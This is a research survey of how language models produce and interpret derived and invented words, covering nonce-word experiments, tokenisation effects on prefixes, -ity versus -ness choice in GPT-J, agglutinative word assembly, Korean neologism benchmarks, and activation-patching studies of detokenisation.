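A language model can't have stored the meaning of a word that doesn't appear in its pretraining text. Nonce words, which researchers invent for an experiment, are certain to be absent from that text if nobody has used the same string before. They avoid the main weakness of comparing well-split and badly split dictionary words, which is that most of those words appear many times in the pretraining text. The method goes back to Jean Berko's "wug test" of 1958. As *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) explains, English speakers choose the plural ending of the invented noun *wug* from its last sound alone, so they must be applying a pattern rather than recalling the plural.

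Producing the right form of a new word and understanding its meaning are separate abilities. A speaker can form the plural *wugs* without knowing what a wug is. Most nonce-word experiments test only the ability to produce the form, partly because an invented stem has no meaning, so a model can't work out what its derivatives mean unless the experimenter defines the stem. Experimenters can test understanding with new combinations of a familiar stem and affix, such as *acneless*, which participants in Marelli and Baroni's study found easy to interpret, or with words coined after a model's pretraining ended.

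### Building a word from its definition

BERT's input often breaks up prefixed stems because word-initial and word-internal tokens differ. This difference also makes prefixed words harder to produce. *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) illustrates this with derivatives of *tiktok*. The definition "a user of tiktok" contains the token *_tiktok*, where the underscore marks the start of a word. To produce *tiktoker*, a model can copy this token and add *er*. To produce *untiktok* ("unfollow on tiktok"), it needs *_un* followed by the unmarked token *tiktok*, or by smaller pieces such as *tik*, *t*, *ok* if the vocabulary lacks that token.

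Lerner and Yvon compared prefixes and suffixes on the same adjectives. In English, they used *un-* and *-ly*, so the correct answer for "not lightfast" was *unlightfast* and for "in a lightfast manner" was *lightfastly*. In French, they used *in-* and *-ment*. They took 14,455 English and 2,313 French adjectives from a database based on Wiktionary and generated another 29,177 English and 8,507 French nonce adjectives, such as *orionful*. They left out adjectives whose spelling changes when the affix is added, so spelling changes don't complicate these results as they do the DelBERT results. Each prompt contained five worked examples and a new definition, and only the exact word counted as correct.

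The tests covered four sizes of the multilingual model BLOOM, from 560 million to 7.1 billion weights, as well as the French–English model CroissantLLM and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2. Suffixed words were much easier for the models than prefixed ones. With real French adjectives, the largest BLOOM produced 56.0 per cent of the words ending in *-ment* but only 26.2 per cent of those beginning with *in-*. Its errors included *incgrandiose* and *in-onirique*. The pattern was the same for real and invented adjectives, so memory of particular words doesn't explain it.

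Larger models did better with prefixes. The smallest versions of BLOOM produced almost none of the prefixed words, while the largest produced some. Lerner and Yvon suggest that a model can learn from enough text that *_tiktok* and *tiktok* are related. To test this, they took every string with both a marked and an unmarked token and found the unmarked token whose vector was closest to the marked token's. The closest token was the same string without the marker in 71.9 per cent of cases for CroissantLLM, 76.3 per cent for the largest BLOOM and 83.0 per cent for Llama-2, which was also the best at the task. CroissantLLM's share rose from 55.2 per cent after 300 billion tokens of pretraining to 71.9 per cent after 3 trillion.

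A higher share correlated with better accuracy on prefixed words (0.64 across the BLOOM models and 0.34 across the stages of CroissantLLM's training). However, many abilities improve with size and training, so these correlations don't show that the match between the vectors caused the improvement. Such a match also can't help when the stem has no unmarked token. For example, BLOOM has no unmarked *pluv*, so it splits *pluvial* into *_pluv*, *ial* but *unpluvial* into *_un*, *pl*, *uv*, *ial*.

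Models also did better on prefixed words when all five examples in the prompt used the same prefix than when the examples mixed prefixes and suffixes.

Inserting a space between affix and stem in both the examples and the expected answer helped most. The target then became *un pluvial*, with the tokens *_un*, *_pluv*, *ial*, so the stem had the same tokens as in the definition. All the models, even the smallest BLOOM, reached near-perfect accuracy for both prefixes and suffixes. Suffixed words improved because BPE doesn't always preserve the stem in them either; for example, it can split *lightfastly* into *_light*, *fastly*.

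This is strong evidence that mismatched tokens cause the difficulty, because the same examples without the space gave much worse results. But a model could reach near-perfect accuracy here without knowing what *un-* or *pluvial* means. When every example has the same prefix, it only has to copy the adjective from the definition and put *un* in front of it. The models are also old and small by current standards, and the trend in CroissantLLM suggests that more pretraining reduces the problem.

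### Choosing between *-ity* and *-ness*

English has two common suffixes for turning adjectives into nouns, *-ity* (*availability*) and *-ness* (*selfishness*). Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study whether GPT-J forms new nouns by rule or by analogy with stored words. They chose GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, because its training text, the Pile, is public.

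The researchers generated 50 made-up adjectives for each of the endings *-able*, *-ish*, *-ive* and *-ous*, including *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. Neither the adjectives nor the nouns derived from them occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, the researchers used 12 prompts to compare the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the nouns in *-ity* and *-ness*. They then compared GPT-J's choices with those of two much simpler models from psychology, trained on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile.

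The first, the Minimal Generalization Learner, compares pairs of words and uses the sounds they share to form increasingly general rules, such as "add *-ity* after *-tive*". It scores each rule's reliability as the share of matching words that follow the rule, adjusted for the uncertainty of having few such words. For a new adjective, it applies the most reliable rule that fits.

The second, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It is an exemplar model, meaning that it stores all the examples and compares each new adjective with them. In the 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues describe its decision simply: it chooses the suffix with the highest total similarity. For *-ness*, the total can be written as

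score(*-ness*) = sum of [similarity(new adjective, stored adjective) × weight of the stored noun]

where the sum covers all stored adjectives with a noun in *-ness*. The score for *-ity* works the same way. Similarity depends on sound, and a few very similar adjectives can outweigh many less similar ones.

Both models come in two versions, which the study calls "type-based" and "token-based". The type-based version counts each noun once, so every weight in the formula is 1. The token-based version counts every occurrence, so the weight is the noun's frequency in the Pile. Here, "token" means an occurrence of a word, not a piece of one.

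The nonce adjective *pepulative* shows how the models differ.

1. Both versions of the rule learner find that their most reliable matching rule adds *-ity* after *-tive*, so they choose *pepulativity*.
2. The exemplar model that counts each noun once also chooses *pepulativity*. Among adjectives in *-lative*, it finds 88 nouns in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*.
3. The exemplar model that counts occurrences chooses *pepulativeness*. Some of the most similar adjectives have very frequent nouns in *-ness*. For example, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* 26 times. If *s* is the similarity of *manipulative* to *pepulative*, this one neighbour adds 1,544 × *s* to the score for *-ness* and only 26 × *s* to the score for *-ity*.
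4. GPT-J also chooses *pepulativeness*.

The table shows the share of nonce adjectives for which each model made the same choice as GPT-J, averaged over the prompts.

| Ending | Rules, each noun once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, each noun once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| *-ish* | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
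| *-ous* | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

The regular endings can't distinguish between rules and analogy, because all four models always predicted *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*. For the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J most closely. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy.

The evidence for this is moderate. On *-ive*, the best exemplar model's lead over the rule learner that counts occurrences was not statistically significant. The exemplar model also disagreed with GPT-J on about three in ten words for each ending. Some of this disagreement could come from tokenisation, which neither simple model uses. GPT-J's probability for a noun is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a noun split into more tokens may get a lower probability.

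### Frequency effects on regular words

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for variable ones, as some psychologists have proposed for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words and added six endings, such as *-less* and *-al*. They selected adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured how much higher a probability GPT-J assigned to that noun than to the missing one. They compared the results for nouns that occur at most 10 times with those for nouns that occur more than 100 times.

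GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than rare ones for every adjective ending and every prompt, including very regular endings such as *-ish* and *-less*. Frequency should make no difference if GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule and didn't store them. The effect was larger for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete more, and the degree of competition accounted for 75 per cent of the variation between endings. An exemplar model predicts this. When all the similar adjectives take *-ness*, they are enough to determine the suffix even for a rare noun. When similar adjectives take different suffixes, the model depends more on having seen the noun itself.

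GPT-J also stores many individual nouns. Across 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, it preferred the more frequent noun 89.5 per cent of the time. The figure was still 84.2 per cent for adjectives ending in *-ive* and 78.8 per cent for those ending in *-ous*, although these endings do not reliably predict which noun is more frequent.

These results count against theories in which regular complex words are never stored. They are weaker evidence against a model that stores familiar words and also has a rule for new ones, because its stored words would also show a frequency effect. Only nonce words can show what GPT-J does without a stored form, but with regular endings the two explanations predict the same choices.

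### How people's choices differ from those of the models

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the nonce adjectives. The researchers asked GPT-4 the same question directly because they had no access to its probabilities. The table shows how often each model agreed with the speakers' majority choice on the variable endings.

| Model | *-ive* | *-ous* |
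|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, each noun once | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| Rules, each noun once | 0.720 | 0.560 |
| Exemplars, every occurrence | 0.700 | 0.520 |
| Rules, every occurrence | 0.680 | 0.520 |
| GPT-J | 0.632 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4 | 0.440 | 0.400 |

The exemplar model that counts each noun once matched people's choices most closely, and the two language models, GPT-J and GPT-4, matched them least. According to Hofmann and colleagues, this is because people are influenced by how many different words follow a pattern, whereas the language models are influenced by how often each of those words occurs. One very frequent noun can therefore affect a language model's choice much more than a person's.

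However, the human majority is an unreliable standard here. Each word received only 11 judgments, and Hofmann and colleagues report very low agreement between participants. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.096 for *-ive* and 0.054 for *-ous*, compared with 0.899 for *-ish*. With 50 words per ending, the best model beat the second best on *-ive* by two words. GPT-4's scores are low enough to suggest that its choices had little to do with people's, but the proposed explanation fits well only for *-ous*. The exemplar model that counts occurrences matched GPT-4 on 80 per cent of the *-ous* words but only 50 per cent of the *-ive* words, which is no better than guessing.

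A rare word such as *precancellation* can seem familiar to people because they know its parts, *pre-*, *cancel* and *-ation*. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 words from an older collection of familiarity ratings, all with fewer than 10,000 occurrences in the Pile. Of these, 1,005 consist of a simpler word and one or more affixes, and people rated them as significantly more familiar than the other 1,830. GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower average frequency. Across all 19,320 words in the collection, frequency explained 75 per cent of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but only 37 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

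Recognisable parts don't seem to make a rare word more probable for GPT-J. GPT-J may still use the parts to interpret the word, because probability measures how predictable a word is to a model, and an unpredictable word can be easy to understand. The meaning of *precancellation*, for example, is clear, but people rarely have reason to use it.

The choice between *-ity* and *-ness* also tells us little about how a model handles meaning. *Pepulativity* and *pepulativeness* would both mean the quality of being pepulative, so a model can choose between them by form alone. The experiments show that a model's treatment of a new word can depend on particular similar words it has stored. They don't show whether it interprets an unseen word such as *tribalize* by combining *tribal* and *-ize*, by analogy with other words in *-ize*, or doesn't interpret it at all. Hofmann and colleagues didn't vary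 how the words were split, so we also can't tell from the results whether better splits would change the choices.

### Assembling long words in Turkish and Finnish

Turkish and Finnish are agglutinative languages, which form long words by adding one affix after another, so researchers can use them to test whether a model can combine many familiar parts. In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a stem and a shuffled list of affixes and asked for the complete word. For Turkish *arabaları*, a model would receive the stem *araba* and the affixes *ı* and *lar*. The words had up to seven affixes in Turkish and six in Finnish, and included both inflection and derivation. In a second version, the researchers replaced the stem with a nonce word and gave the original stem as its definition.

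GPT-4 outperformed the other models, which included versions of Gemini, Qwen and Aya, but was far behind native speakers. It trailed them in Turkish by 43 percentage points with real stems and 51 with nonce stems, and in Finnish by 41 and 49 points. Nonce stems lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10 points, and people's by 3 points in Turkish and 1.7 in Finnish. As the number of affixes increased, GPT-4's accuracy in Turkish fell almost to zero, but people did about equally well on short and long words. The human figures come from only two speakers per language, who completed 60 or 70 items, but the gap is too large for this to matter much.

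Much of the difficulty was in ordering the affixes. When the prompt listed them in the right order, so that a model only had to join them, performance improved by up to 20 per cent. With invented stems, 79 per cent of GPT-4's wrong answers were ungrammatical words, compared with 31 per cent with real stems. Many of its other errors with real stems were genuine words that didn't follow the instructions, often with extra affixes. Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards frequent words, which suggests that stored words can interfere when a model has to build a specific form.

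In a separate task, the models judged whether a combination of stem and affixes was valid. Their individual judgments were much better than chance but less consistent across different orders of the same affixes. When a model got credit only for judging every order of a set of affixes correctly, GPT-4 trailed people by 19 points on real Turkish stems and by 47 points on invented ones.

To test whether tokenisation was responsible, Ismayilzada and colleagues replaced the morphemes in the prompt with the pieces that GPT-4's tokeniser makes of the finished Turkish word. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, which they take as a sign that tokenisation may not be the main problem. But the test changed only which pieces GPT-4 had to put together. GPT-4 had still learned Turkish from text that its tokeniser often split badly, and the test doesn't measure how well it would have done if it had learned from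 better splits.

Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested whether words were grammatical, not whether models understood them. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on both real and nonce words in Arabic, so the weakness with nonce stems isn't universal.

### New words in Korean

Newly coined words can test understanding because they have real meanings that a model can get right or wrong. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and dated each by its earliest known use, so they could separate those that appeared before a model's training data ended from those that appeared afterwards. They asked 21 models to define words from 2020 or later, first from the word alone and then with one sentence in which someone had used it. Another language model compared the answers with reference definitions.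 The table gives the percentage of fully correct definitions.

| Models | Word alone, before cutoff | Word alone, after cutoff | With a sentence, before cutoff | With a sentence, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 57.5 | 19.5 | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 62.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.9 | 25.8 | 71.9 | 51.8 |
| Average of 13 proprietary models | 34.7 | 11.1 | 51.7 | 31.2 |
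| Average of 8 open-weight models | 11.1 | 1.1 | 31.4 | 15.3 |

The fall from 34.7 to 11.1 per cent suggests that the proprietary models had stored the meanings of many of the older words. They could seldom work out the meaning of a new word from its form alone. The true rate may be lower, because some words probably circulated before their earliest known use. The figures for the newest models are less precise, since few words had appeared after their cutoffs. GPT-5.6 sol's 19.5 per cent is based on 82 words and has a margin of error of about 8 points.

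Giving models a single sentence of context raised their scores on new words by about 20 points. Models did better when they only had to choose which of four words fitted a gap in a sentence. The proprietary models averaged 83.3 per cent on this task for new words, compared with 31.2 per cent when they had to define the words using a sentence as context. Context can therefore hide a failure to interpret the word itself.

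Accuracy also depends heavily on how much of its source words a new word keeps. Abbreviations were the hardest type for every model when it had a sentence to work from, and blends were also among the hardest. Both leave out parts of words that would help show the meaning. The abbreviation *gapbunssa* ("sudden awkward silence") keeps only one syllable from each of three words. The blend *hokangseu*, for a holiday in a hotel, combines fragments of *hotel* and *vacance*. Context helped most with blends, raising accuracy by 25 points. Better tokenisation could do little for either type, because splitting a word differently can't restore the missing syllables.

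Kim and colleagues also compared transparent words, whose parts indicate their meaning, with opaque ones. Among older words for institutional topics, GPT-5.6 sol defined 77 per cent of the transparent words and 37 per cent of the opaque ones. Claude Sonnet 5 defined 62 and 8 per cent. One would expect such large gaps if the models work out meanings from parts. However, these words appeared before the models' cutoffs, so the models could have stored some of them.

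Dividing a word into plausible parts can still give the wrong meaning. Models wrongly interpreted *naesegabul*, which abbreviates a longer phrase, as a compound of *naese* and *gabul*. They also misinterpreted the Korean for "TACO trade" because the acronym looks like an existing word.

KoAGE also provides evidence that models can produce a word without understanding it. When Kim and colleagues gave proprietary models the components of words they had failed to define, the models produced the exact word 37.4 per cent of the time on average. Combining the components doesn't require knowing what the word means.

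A model may fail to analyse a word's structure correctly even when it is given the definition. Kim and colleagues asked the models to identify how each word was formed, for example by derivation or blending. Adding the correct definition raised the proprietary models' accuracy by 10.8 points for words after the cutoff but by only 3.3 points for older ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models keep their earlier analysis of a familiar word even when the definition contradicts it. With definitions, five recent models identified 82 per cent of blends but only 65 per cent of derivations.

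*KoNeoBench* (2026), which tests models on new Korean words from newspapers, found similar weaknesses. Its best model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of only 49.96 on one task, and models often failed to identify the words that a new word was built from. Example sentences improved the scores of most models by more than 10 per cent.

These results apply only partly to derived words. Just 489 of the 4,271 entries in KoAGE were formed by adding an affix, as in *haiboljok* ("highball tribe"), where *-jok* marks a group of people, so the overall averages mostly reflect blends, abbreviations, compounds and fixed phrases. KoAGE also doesn't compare well-split and badly split words, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from tokenisation.

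### The missing test for English

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test of how well the latest models understand unseen English derivatives. Recent experiments with nonce words have tested related abilities. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) included English but tested inflection. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026) also tested inflection, and found that small models trained on Spanish verbs didn't extend an irregular pattern to nonce verbs the way people do.

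*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, because it tests whether models can interpret English nonce words. The models could work out a new word's meaning from the preceding text. They did less well with adjectives such as *asleep*, which can follow a verb ("the child is asleep") but not precede a noun ("the asleep child"). People extend this restriction to nonce adjectives of the same kind, but the models applied it only to familiar ones. Neither experiment requires a model to combine the meanings of a stem and an affix.

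A direct test would use words that combine familiar parts but are absent from a model's pretraining text, such as *tribalize* and *templatize*. The model would define each word without context, and the test would compare its accuracy on words whose stems the tokeniser keeps intact with its accuracy on words whose stems the tokeniser splits. The two groups would need to be similar in length, transparency and stem frequency, so that a difference in accuracy could be attributed to the splits.

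## How models assemble words from pieces internally

A language model's output often can't show whether the model recalled a word's meaning or worked it out from the parts. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for detokenisation, the process that combines a split word's tokens into a single representation of the word. They have good evidence of it for familiar words, but much less for unseen ones.

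A model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, the main model in these experiments, has 32. Each token starts with its learned vector, and every layer adds to it. The running total is the token's hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's hidden state separately.

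BERT's attention can use tokens on both sides, but in GPT and Llama models a token receives information only from earlier ones. If a tokeniser splits *unhappiness* into *un*, *h*, *appiness*, only the last of these tokens can combine information from all three in these models. Researchers therefore look for a representation of the whole word in the hidden state of its last token.

A classifier can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model does. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of its internal activity from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output shifts towards the first run's, the copied activity carries information that affects the output.

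### The inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Tokens kept their typical positions, so the *ing* of *directing* would also end a nonword. A classifier labelled each item by comparing the hidden state of its last token with those of known examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent when the classifier used the second-to-last token of longer words, so the signal seems to depend on the word being complete.

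Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model recovers the particular word. They took words that have their own token, split them into pieces (*cats* into *ca* + *ts*, for example), and checked whether the hidden state of the last piece was closer to the vector for the whole word than to any other token's vector. This was true in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of the words. When they introduced a typing error instead, the figure was 66 per cent.

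Words that the tokeniser normally splits have no vector of their own to compare with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the last token into a word-repetition prompt. The model wrote out the complete word from this single vector in 77.4 per cent of cases, counting a word as a success if the vector from any layer worked.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words much larger than its token vocabulary. In their account, attention first gathers the pieces at the word's last token, and the feed-forward blocks then retrieve the word. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to 90 per cent. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found a similar tendency in GPT-2, whose first-layer attention favours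 tokens that are close together and related.

To test the role of the feed-forward blocks, Kaplan and colleagues split words before the endings *-ing*, *-ion* and *-est*, as in *eat* + *ing*. Llama normally recovered 85 per cent of these words. When they removed the blocks' output wherever it resembled the whole word, in about 5 per cent of the layers, recovery fell to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect.

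This test is partly circular, because it removes whatever resembles the word and then checks whether the hidden state still resembles the word. A test with country names avoids this problem. When the researchers split the names in two and asked for each country's capital, Llama answered 88 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell to 74 per cent when they removed outputs at random and to 41 per cent when they removed outputs that resembled the country's name. The model therefore relies on these outputs to retrieve facts about the country.

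The 22.6 per cent of words that Llama never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest. But repeating a word tests whether the vector preserves its form, not whether the model knows its meaning. The words also came from Wikipedia articles, so most had probably appeared in the pretraining data. For these reasons, the figure does not estimate how many unseen words a model fails to interpret.

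The recovered vectors contain more than spelling. Kaplan and colleagues used them to give Llama new tokens for whole words, training only the added entries. The model then predicted the next token correctly 51.9 per cent of the time on Wikipedia text, close to the original 52.2 per cent. New tokens based on the average of each word's pieces lowered accuracy to 47.3 per cent.

### What happens to the pieces

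Llama-2's tokeniser splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he*, *astern*, none of which means "north" or "east". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to identify a token and its neighbours from the token's hidden state. The classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a split word, for that token and the ones before it. The same happened at the end of names such as *Star Wars*, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suggest it occurs when the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole.

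They argue that models need stored words because the meaning of *patrolling* doesn't follow from its tokens, *pat* and *rolling*. But a person can work out the meaning by dividing the word into *patrol* and *-ing*. In this case the model needs a stored word because of how the tokeniser splits it, and storage can't help with an unseen word that is split in the same way.

Erasure is an unreliable sign that a model has stored a particular word. Feucht and colleagues used it to list the implicit vocabulary of Llama-2-7B from 500 Wikipedia articles and obtained about 1,800 token sequences. Of these, 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names, but the list contained less than 2 per cent of the split words in the articles. They also tested only known names, leaving open what happens with plausible invented ones.

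The model retains some information about the pieces because the earlier tokens keep their own hidden states. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that models copy text in two parallel ways. Some attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention, copy token by token. Others copy meanings and attend to the ends of split words, where the whole-word representation forms.

Models also retain grammatical information about words. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models, representing each split word by its last token. In every layer, simple classifiers could identify inflectional features such as plural or past tense with at least 90 per cent accuracy for English. Their accuracy at identifying the dictionary word, such as *walk* for *walked*, started high and declined in later layers. This difference may be partly because there are far more dictionary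 words than grammatical categories to choose from.

Models can also assemble units that are longer than a token but shorter than a word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *Layla*, which the tokeniser splits into *L*, *ay*, *la*. The model could reproduce *Lay* from the hidden state of *ay* in the first layer, and *Layla* from the hidden state of *la* in the fifth. The researchers found similar step-by-step merging in several languages, mostly of pieces at the beginning of a word.

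This could help with an unseen word whose stem comes first, since the model might rebuild the stem before combining it with the suffix. It is less clear whether this would help with *superannoying*, where the broken stem follows a prefix. Mehta and colleagues looked for strings of tokens rather than morphemes, so their results don't show whether models favour stems.

Rebuilding words from their pieces depends at least partly on attention within the word. Yang and colleagues gave models text split into single characters and blocked attention between characters that normally belong to the same token. Doing this in the early layers substantially reduced both the recovery of the normal tokens and accuracy on questions.

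### Two steps in an early layer

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to find where a model combines the pieces. They worked with 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama-2-7B, so that they could compare a split word with the same word left whole. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the similarity between two hidden states near the end of the model:

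canonicity = cosine similarity(last token of the split word, single token for the whole word)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Splits with higher canonicity were also more likely to give the same most probable next token as the whole word. The two tokens matched in 78 per cent of cases for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24 per cent for the lowest fifth.

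Busigin and Pinter then built pairs of words whose splits shared a token, choosing one word that the model recovered well and one that it recovered badly.

| Shared token | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | *po* + *or* | 0.91 | *err* + *or* | 0.48 |
| First | *fo* + *lder* | 0.94 | *fo* + *od* | 0.51 |

The pairs separate the work of attention from that of the feed-forward block.

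1. *Poor* and *error* have the same last token here, so any difference at that token must come from the first one, through attention. The researchers copied the attention output at *or* in Layer 1 from the *poor* run into the *error* run. (They count from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.) The model's final representation moved towards *poor*. Over 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53 per cent of the gap between the failed and the successful run.
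2. *Folder* and *food* share the first token, so attention passes on nearly the same signal in both. Copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap. Copying the output of the Layer 1 feed-forward block closed 53 per cent, over 6,254 pairs.

Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention sends a signal about the first token to the last one, where the feed-forward block combines it with the last token's own vector. Each patch closes only about half of the gap, so other components must contribute too. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added.

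Attention also passes information between separate words, so the researchers repeated the first patch on phrases such as *the cat* and *a cat*. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for phrases and 50.8 per cent for split words. The patches also changed predictions. After the attention patch, the failed run's most probable next token matched the successful word's in 27.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.5 per cent. Unpatched successful splits matched in 60.4 per cent of cases.

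Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble, though not in proportion. The last token had most of the information it needed by Layer 2 in two-token words and by Layer 6 in six-token words. The middle tokens help by passing on information from the first token.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The number of layers needed depended on how a model represents token order. In most of the models, attention had direct access to the distance between tokens, and those using the now common rotary method needed one to five layers. GPT-2 and other models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten.

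Busigin and Pinter found that a simple classifier could predict whether a split would succeed from Llama-2-7B's hidden state as early as Layer 2. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random successful split above a random failed one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the classifier reached 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. However, they used only the most and least successful fifths of the splits, which are the easiest to tell apart.

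### Retrieval or gradual composition

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a word, whereas Busigin and Pinter describe it as gradually composing one. To test these accounts, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the Layer 1 feed-forward block by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. The word never appeared suddenly, and they take this to rule out a discrete lookup.

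The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the factor scales the block's output after any lookup has finished. If the block had retrieved a stored vector, half strength would add half of that vector, and canonicity could still change smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their inner lexicon as "soft" rather than as a strict dictionary, because several vectors may combine to form a word and more than one layer may supply it.

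The two studies also measure different stages. Patching shows when the last token has enough information for later layers to complete the word. Kaplan and colleagues measured when the hidden state resembles the word, which happened reliably only from about layer 8 for artificially split words. A model could combine the pieces early and retrieve the word's stored features later.

In both studies, the model succeeds on an artificially split word if it arrives at the representation it already has for the whole word. Under the two-route theory, this is still recall, even if the model reaches the stored word gradually and from unusual pieces, so neither account shows that the model computes a new meaning.

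Some recent models have a separate component for storing token sequences. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, which uses the last few tokens to look up a learned vector in a table. A gate reduces the vector's influence if it doesn't suit the context. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two Engram layers, and the gates tend to open for fixed phrases and multi-token names. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar lookup. Such a table could hold a meaning for a frequent sequence such as *mob*, *ili*, *ze*. It has no learned entry for a sequence that never occurred in training, although shorter sequences within it may have one.

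### Why *ad* + *vanced* works and *advance* + *d* fails

Splitting a word into meaningful pieces does not guarantee that a model will recognise it. Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B handled *advanced* better as *ad* + *vanced*, which breaks the stem, than as *advance* + *d*, which keeps the stem whole and separates the ending. After *ad* + *vanced*, the model's predictions were almost the same as after the whole word and included *technology*. After *advance* + *d*, it predicted *raft* and *iet*, which would complete *draft* and *diet*, so it seems to have treated *d* as the beginning of a new word.

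The *e* in *advanced* belongs to both *advance* and *-ed*, so the boundary between them is debatable. *Shown* divides more clearly into *show* and *-n*.

| Word | Input | Canonicity | Most probable next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *shown* | whole word | | *in*, *on*, *below* |
| | *sh* + *own* | 0.96 | *in*, *on*, *below* |
| | *show* + *n* | 0.29 | *ights*, *roll*, *eth* |
| *median* | whole word | | *household*, *income*, *sal* |
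| | *med* + *ian* | 0.92 | *et*, *income*, *of* |
| | *media* + *n* | 0.26 | *ation*, *in*, *ama* |

A valid boundary is therefore not enough, because the model also has to connect the last piece to the stem before it. These failures probably occur because *d* and *n* appear in very many words, while *vanced* fits hardly any English word except *advanced* and so almost identifies it. This would also explain why *c* + *ried* works better than *cr* + *ied*, since more words end in *ied* than in *ried*. It can't explain the difference between *po* + *or* and *err* + *or*, which end in the same token.

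These examples come from the words with the largest differences between their best and worst splits, so they don't show how often valid splits fail. The 85 per cent recovery rate for words like *eat* + *ing* suggests that valid splits usually work when the ending is a longer, more recognisable piece. In this respect, *tribal* + *ize* is closer to *eat* + *ing* than to *advance* + *d*.

Invalid boundaries can also hide an affix. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) describes Haslett's (2025) finding that models misjudge French *entrons* ("we enter") as unlike *portons* and *sortons*. All three end in *-ons*, but in *entrons* the ending is inside the token *rons*. Tokenisation can therefore influence which similarities a model detects even in familiar words.

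### Words without a token of their own

Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments need a single-token version of every word as a reference, which excludes all words that the tokeniser normally splits, such as *tribalize* and *templatize*. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that detokenisation arguably matters most for these words, and that their method can't show whether the same two steps apply to them.

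Other studies suggest that models have some of what they would need to compute a derived word's meaning. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested whether adding the vectors of two pieces approximates the vector of the whole word. They used 3,432 English words and six models, and fitted one linear transformation per comparison to align the sums with the whole-word vectors. They could identify complex words such as *intensive* from the sums more accurately than simple words such as *limit*.

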